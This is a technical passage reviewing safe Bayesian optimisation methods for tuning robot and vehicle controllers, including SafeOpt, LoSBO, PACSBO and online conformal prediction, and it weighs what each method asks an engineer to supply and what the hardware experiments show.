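Fiedler and colleagues compared LoSBO with SafeOpt on the same kind of simulated functions as before, all with a single gain. LoSBO had no violations. Its average final performance was 90.9 per cent, about 2 percentage points higher than SafeOpt's with β = 2 and 8 points higher than SafeOpt's with a calculated β and the correct norm. About 2 in 10,000 LoSBO runs never started.

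So when the slope limit was right, the robot didn't need the GP's confidence intervals to stay safe, and relying on them slowed the search. This partly supports the simple search, but LoSBO's slope limit was only 10 per cent above the true maximum, and few engineers will know the maximum that closely. LoSBO also still used a GP to choose which permitted settings to try next, so the simulations don't show that a search without any model would find equally good gains.

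They do show that the rule for which settings the robot may try is separate from the rule for choosing among them. If an algorithm tries only settings that really are safe, it can choose among them in any way without causing a violation. In LoSBO, setting β to 2 therefore doesn't compromise safety, and the engineer can even change β or re-estimate the kernel during the run.

SafeOpt chooses its tests from potential expanders and maximisers, mainly so that the search can be proved to eventually find the best reachable setting. LoSBO uses the same rule, but the proof no longer applies. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO would fail to explore some unusual functions properly, though they did not come across one. For searches with more parameters, they also propose a variant called LoS-GP-UCB, which drops expanders and maximisers and picks the permitted setting with the highest upper confidence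 bound on performance.

### Calculating β

The smallest repair to SafeOpt is to use the calculated β. Fiedler and his co-authors did this in some of their simulations and called the result Real-β-SafeOpt. The engineer still has to supply B and SafeOpt's other inputs, but other people can now dispute her choice of B.

Apparently no one had tested this version on hardware by early 2025. Menn and colleagues wrote then that, to the best of their knowledge, all applications of safe Bayesian optimisation used heuristics instead of determining a norm bound.

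### A slope limit instead of a norm

For LoSBO, the engineer supplies L, E and a safe seed. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation, and say that practitioners have to judge such assumptions case by case. The engineer should not estimate L from tests on the robot, because those tests would already have to be safe.

Tokmak and colleagues doubt that this helps, because the slope limit and the noise limit are both unknown in practice, and estimating the slope limit, or Lipschitz constant, is about as hard as estimating a norm. They also point out, while arguing for a different remedy, that functions are likely to be roughest where the robot becomes unstable. Their example is a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a number *a* at every time step. At *a* = 0.9999 the distance slowly shrinks, and at *a* = 1.0001 it grows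 exponentially.

This looks like a serious problem for slope limits. Suppose a test lasts 500 steps, the system starts at distance 1, and the safety value is g(a) = 2 − a⁵⁰⁰. At a = 1.05, g falls at a rate of about 19 trillion per unit of *a*. If an engineer entered that rate as the slope limit L, exploration could never leave the seed.

But she doesn't need it, because a continuous function has to pass through zero to get from a safe setting to an unsafe one, and only the slope on the safe side determines how soon that can happen. Here the safe side ends at a ≈ 1.0014, where the slope is about 1,000. The published proof assumes that L holds everywhere, but it is enough for L to hold wherever g is at or above the limit, provided that every point on the straight line between two possible settings is also a possible setting. A cliff beyond the limit doesn't harm the certificate, but one that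 starts well inside the safe region still would.

Slopes have another advantage if the engineer gets her numbers from a simulator, because small errors in the simulator can distort a norm far more than a slope. A real robot's performance may have small ripples that the simulator leaves out. Halving a ripple's wavelength without changing its height doubles its slope but quadruples its curvature. With one gain, the norm for the Matérn 3/2 kernel depends on curvature as well as slope, and the norm for the squared exponential kernel depends on derivatives of every order.

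The noise limit, E, is the weak point. LoSBO's theorem requires that the noise never exceed E, whereas SafeOpt's allows normally distributed noise, which has no upper limit. If the noise is normal and the engineer sets E to three standard deviations, there is about a 4 per cent chance that at least one of 30 readings will be too high by more than E. Such a reading need not cause a safety violation, but the guarantee is no longer certain.

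Fiedler and colleagues point out that noise can push the reading for a safe setting below the safety limit, so somebody may press the emergency stop unnecessarily. To avoid such false alarms, they suggest setting E to twice the largest possible noise, as they did in their own simulations. They also note that the noise limit could differ between settings, which would suit a robot whose measurements get noisier near instability.

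### Steering a test car

Menn and colleagues, including co-authors from the automotive supplier ZF, extended LoSBO to several constraints and used it to tune the controller that steers a self-driving test vehicle along a planned path. They describe this as the first real-world implementation of a LoSBO-type algorithm. In each experiment, the car drove one lap of a test track with new controller parameters, and the researchers measured how closely it followed the path and how far it stayed from each safety limit.

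Every constraint has its own L and E, so an engineer with three constraints has to supply six numbers and a safe starting controller. A new setting must pass the test for all of them. (As printed, the rule applies the latest measurement to every certified setting, including ones the car has never used, which would be unsafe. The proof applies it only to the setting the car has just driven with, and presumably the software does too.)

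In the reported experiments, the algorithm improved the car's controller without the car leaving the track or breaking any other constraint. In simulation it performed about as well as the version of SafeOpt that handles several constraints. Re-estimating the kernel's parameters during the search was also tested, which would be risky with SafeOpt but cannot affect safety here.

One premise of the theory behind this experiment is a limit, L, on how much the car's deviation from its path can grow when one steering parameter changes by a given amount. A vehicle engineer can discuss this premise and may already know such a limit from earlier cars. Menn and her co-authors say that a sensitivity analysis or simulation data can give a "reasonable estimate" of L, but the proof needs an upper limit, and an estimate from simulation could be too low for a car on a cold track or with worn tyres. A clean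 record on one vehicle that started from a working controller can't show how much of the safety came from these limits.

### Estimating the norm from data

Two related algorithms still use the norm but try to estimate it. The first is PACSBO ("probably approximately correct safe Bayesian optimisation"), by Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024). It starts from the norm of the GP's predicted function, which can be calculated. With few measurements this is usually lower than the true norm, and it rises towards the true norm as measurements accumulate. Tokmak and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial functions with known norms to predict the true norm from the calculated one and the density of the measurements.

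PACSBO checks the network's prediction, which could be wrong. It generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates their norms, and accepts the prediction only if it exceeds their average by a statistical margin. If the prediction still fails after a maximum number of random functions, the algorithm multiplies it by a safety factor that the engineer chose. In one example with a true norm of 1, the estimate had to be at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The estimate is therefore most conservative at the start, when the robot has the least data.

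The theorem for this check assumes that the true norm is no higher than the average norm of all the random functions the algorithm could generate. The statistical margin covers only the error from generating finitely many of them. An engineer wants to know whether the real robot's function is rougher than the random functions, but the theorem assumes that it isn't. The paper acknowledges that this assumption can fail, especially if the true norm is very large and there are few measurements. It leaves a safety proof for the whole algorithm to later work.

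Tokmak and colleagues supplied one in 2025. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data, discards some of those with the largest norms and uses the largest remaining norm as B. With their settings it can discard nearly 80, so B ends up at roughly the 92nd percentile. The theorem then gives 99 per cent confidence that a run is safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent. That allows violations in about 11 per cent of runs even if every assumption is true, much more than the 1 per cent usual in this field. A stricter setting with the same 1,000 functions would have put B close to the largest norm and slowed the search.

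This theorem assumes that the norm of the robot's function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. The authors acknowledge that the robot's function is fixed, that nobody can sample from whatever process produced it, and that they "impose a prior" on it by generating random functions.

Under that prior, each random function on the full range of one gain is a sum of 500 copies of the kernel, with independent coefficients between −1 and 1 that average zero. Before any data, the expected squared norm is therefore 500 times the average squared coefficient of 1/3, which makes the typical norm about 13. The norm could in principle reach 500, as the paper states, but hardly any of the functions come near that. If an engineer doubled the range of the coefficients, the typical norm would double too. Before the first tests, then, the number of copies and the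 range of the coefficients do the job that B did in SafeOpt.

The authors tested the estimate on 200 artificial functions, and it was too low for only 2 of them, well within the 10 per cent they allow. But these functions had norms between 1 and 10, all below the typical starting value of 13, and they were built in much the same way as the random ones. A harder test would have used functions with norms of 30 or 50. According to the proof, the algorithm also never raises its estimate. If a later test shows that the function is rougher than expected, the bound stays where it was. (The printed pseudocode has the comparison the other way round, which would leave the estimate at its infinite starting value.)

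One PACSBO simulation shows what can happen if the random functions are too smooth. The true norm was 2, but the researchers limited the coefficients to 0.04, which by the same calculation gives a typical norm of only 0.2 before any data. SafeOpt with a norm bound of 0.4 tested an unsafe setting, while PACSBO stayed safe. The statistical check would have accepted almost any estimate, so it could hardly have kept PACSBO safe. The neural network's prediction was apparently good enough without it.

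The 2025 algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tested settings. Tokmak and his co-authors propose this as a remedy for instability, since a steep drop far from the seed then no longer limits exploration near it. In six simulated tasks, including a lunar lander and a walking robot with eight motors, they first trained a controller, then changed the physics and let the algorithm correct the controller. It improved performance in all six tasks without a violation. SafeOpt often caused violations with a low norm bound, and mostly explored little or stopped early with a high one.

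### The pendulum experiments

Both algorithms tuned the first two gains of a controller that keeps the pole of a real Furuta pendulum upright. The set-ups closely follow the one Baumann and his co-authors used for GoSafe.

| | PACSBO (2024) | Tokmak and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on the pendulum | 15 | 30 |
| Safety constraint | Angle of the pole | Minimum control performance |
| Kernel | Matérn 3/2 | Matérn 3/2 |
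| Length-scale, as a share of the search range | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Reported failures | None | None |
| Comparison on the hardware | None | None |

The 2025 experiment started from one safe pair of gains and improved the controller considerably. It is good evidence that the algorithm can explore on real hardware without getting stuck, which is not obvious for a method that calculates β from an estimated norm.

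The pendulum experiment is much weaker evidence that estimating the norm improved safety. SafeOpt and GoSafe had already tuned a similar pendulum without dropping the pole, using a constant β picked by hand, so another experiment without a drop doesn't show that an estimated norm is any safer.

### Limiting how often violations happen

All the methods so far aim for no violations. Online conformal prediction gives that up and limits the fraction of tests that end in one. The basic idea is to adjust the multiplier after every test:

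β_next = β + η · (v − α)

Here α is the fraction of tests that the engineer will allow to break the constraint, η sets the size of the adjustments, and v is 1 if the test broke the constraint and 0 if it didn't. The algorithm becomes more cautious after a violation and slightly less cautious after each safe test.

Suppose α is 0.1, η is 2 and β starts at 2, so a violation raises β by 1.8 and a safe test lowers it by 0.2. Suppose also that whenever β reaches 6, the robot repeats the starting controller until β falls below 6. Then β can never exceed 7.8. V violations in T tests bring β to at least 2 + 2V − 0.2T, so V can be at most 2.9 + 0.1T, which allows 7 violations in 50 tests or 52 in 500. This limit holds for any kernel, norm or slope, as long as the starting controller is safe and the engineer can tell reliably whether a test broke the constraint.

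This is the only approach here that doesn't require knowledge of how the safety function behaves between tests. However, it learns from violations, so it can't prevent the first one. It also tends to commit all the violations it is allowed, because a long safe stretch keeps lowering β until a violation occurs. Setting α to zero would stop β from falling, but the first violation could still happen, and the engineer would again have to choose a starting value of β by hand.

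Seven violations in 50 tests may be acceptable for a drone that survives most crashes, and the jumping robot that Marco and his co-authors trained failed 10 times in 50. For a car on a test track, limiting the fraction of violations is useful only if the safety limits are set well short of the point where damage occurs. None of the hardware experiments described here used this method.

### Which of the new inputs can an engineer check?

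| Method | What the engineer supplies instead of a constant β | How she could find out that it is wrong | Hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-β-SafeOpt | A norm bound | Two readings that differ by more than the bound allows | Apparently none by early 2025 |
| LoSBO and its extension by Menn and colleagues | A slope limit and a hard noise limit for each constraint | Two readings that differ by more than the limits allow; repeated tests for the noise | One test vehicle, no violations reported |
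| PACSBO | The range and number of random coefficients, a safety factor and training data for a neural network | Data that call for a larger norm than the random functions have | One pendulum, 15 tests, no failures |
| Tokmak and colleagues (2025) | The range and number of random coefficients, and a tolerated risk that the norm estimate is too low | As for PACSBO | One pendulum, 30 tests, no failures |
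| Online conformal prediction | A tolerated fraction of violations and a setting that is always safe | By counting violations | None described here |

Apart from conformal prediction, these methods replace one kind of prior knowledge with another. Even when the norm is estimated from data, any upper limit on it rests partly on an assumption about places where nobody has measured, because the data can't rule out a spike there. Tokmak and his co-authors put that assumption into the way they generate random functions. It may be a better assumption than a guessed B, since it adapts to the data, but an engineer would find it at least as hard to judge, because few engineers know what coefficients to expect in a kernel expansion.

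The exchange that LoSBO offers seems the most useful one for hardware, because slopes and noise have units. An engineer can compare L with a simulation, an earlier robot or a colleague's experience, and she can keep checking it during the run. For each pair of tests, she subtracts 2E from the difference between the readings and divides by the distance between the settings. If E is right, the function is at least that steep somewhere between them. If the highest such slope gets close to L, she can stop and choose a larger L while every test so far has been safe. If it stays at a tenth of L, she may be wasting experiments, but she should be slow to lower L, because the robot may not have reached the steepest part of the function yet.
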